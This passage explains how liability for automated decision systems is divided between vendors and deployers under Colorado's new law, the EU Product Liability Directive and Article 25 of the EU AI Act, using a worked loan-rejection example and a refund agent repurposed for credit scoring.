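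Colorado's new law divides fault among companies according to their relative responsibility when an automated decision violates the state's discrimination laws (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology*, developers are liable only for uses they intended, documented, marketed or agreed to in a contract, while deployers remain liable for their own acts.

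Suppose a court awards a rejected loan applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 70% responsible and the bank 30%. The bank would owe $30,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant may never receive the other $70,000, because the law creates no new "joint and several" liability, which would let the applicant claim the full amount from either company. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets an injured person claim the full amount from any liable company. But it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not purely financial losses such as an unpaid refund.

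Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* quotes the provision that makes an indemnity for a company's own discriminatory acts "contrary to public policy and void". Neither the bank nor the vendor could use their contract to avoid paying for its own discrimination.

In the European Union, a deployer can take on the vendor's legal duties. Article 25 of the AI Act treats a deployer as the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the deployer only puts its name on the system, a contract can allocate the duties differently. When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider must generally cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.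 The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their suppliers on information and technical access.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone most of them until December 2027. A system that assesses people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, while an agent that only refunds fees probably would not. A European bank that let its refund agent start scoring loan applicants could therefore become responsible, as a provider, for testing and documenting the agent, even though the bank had built none of it.
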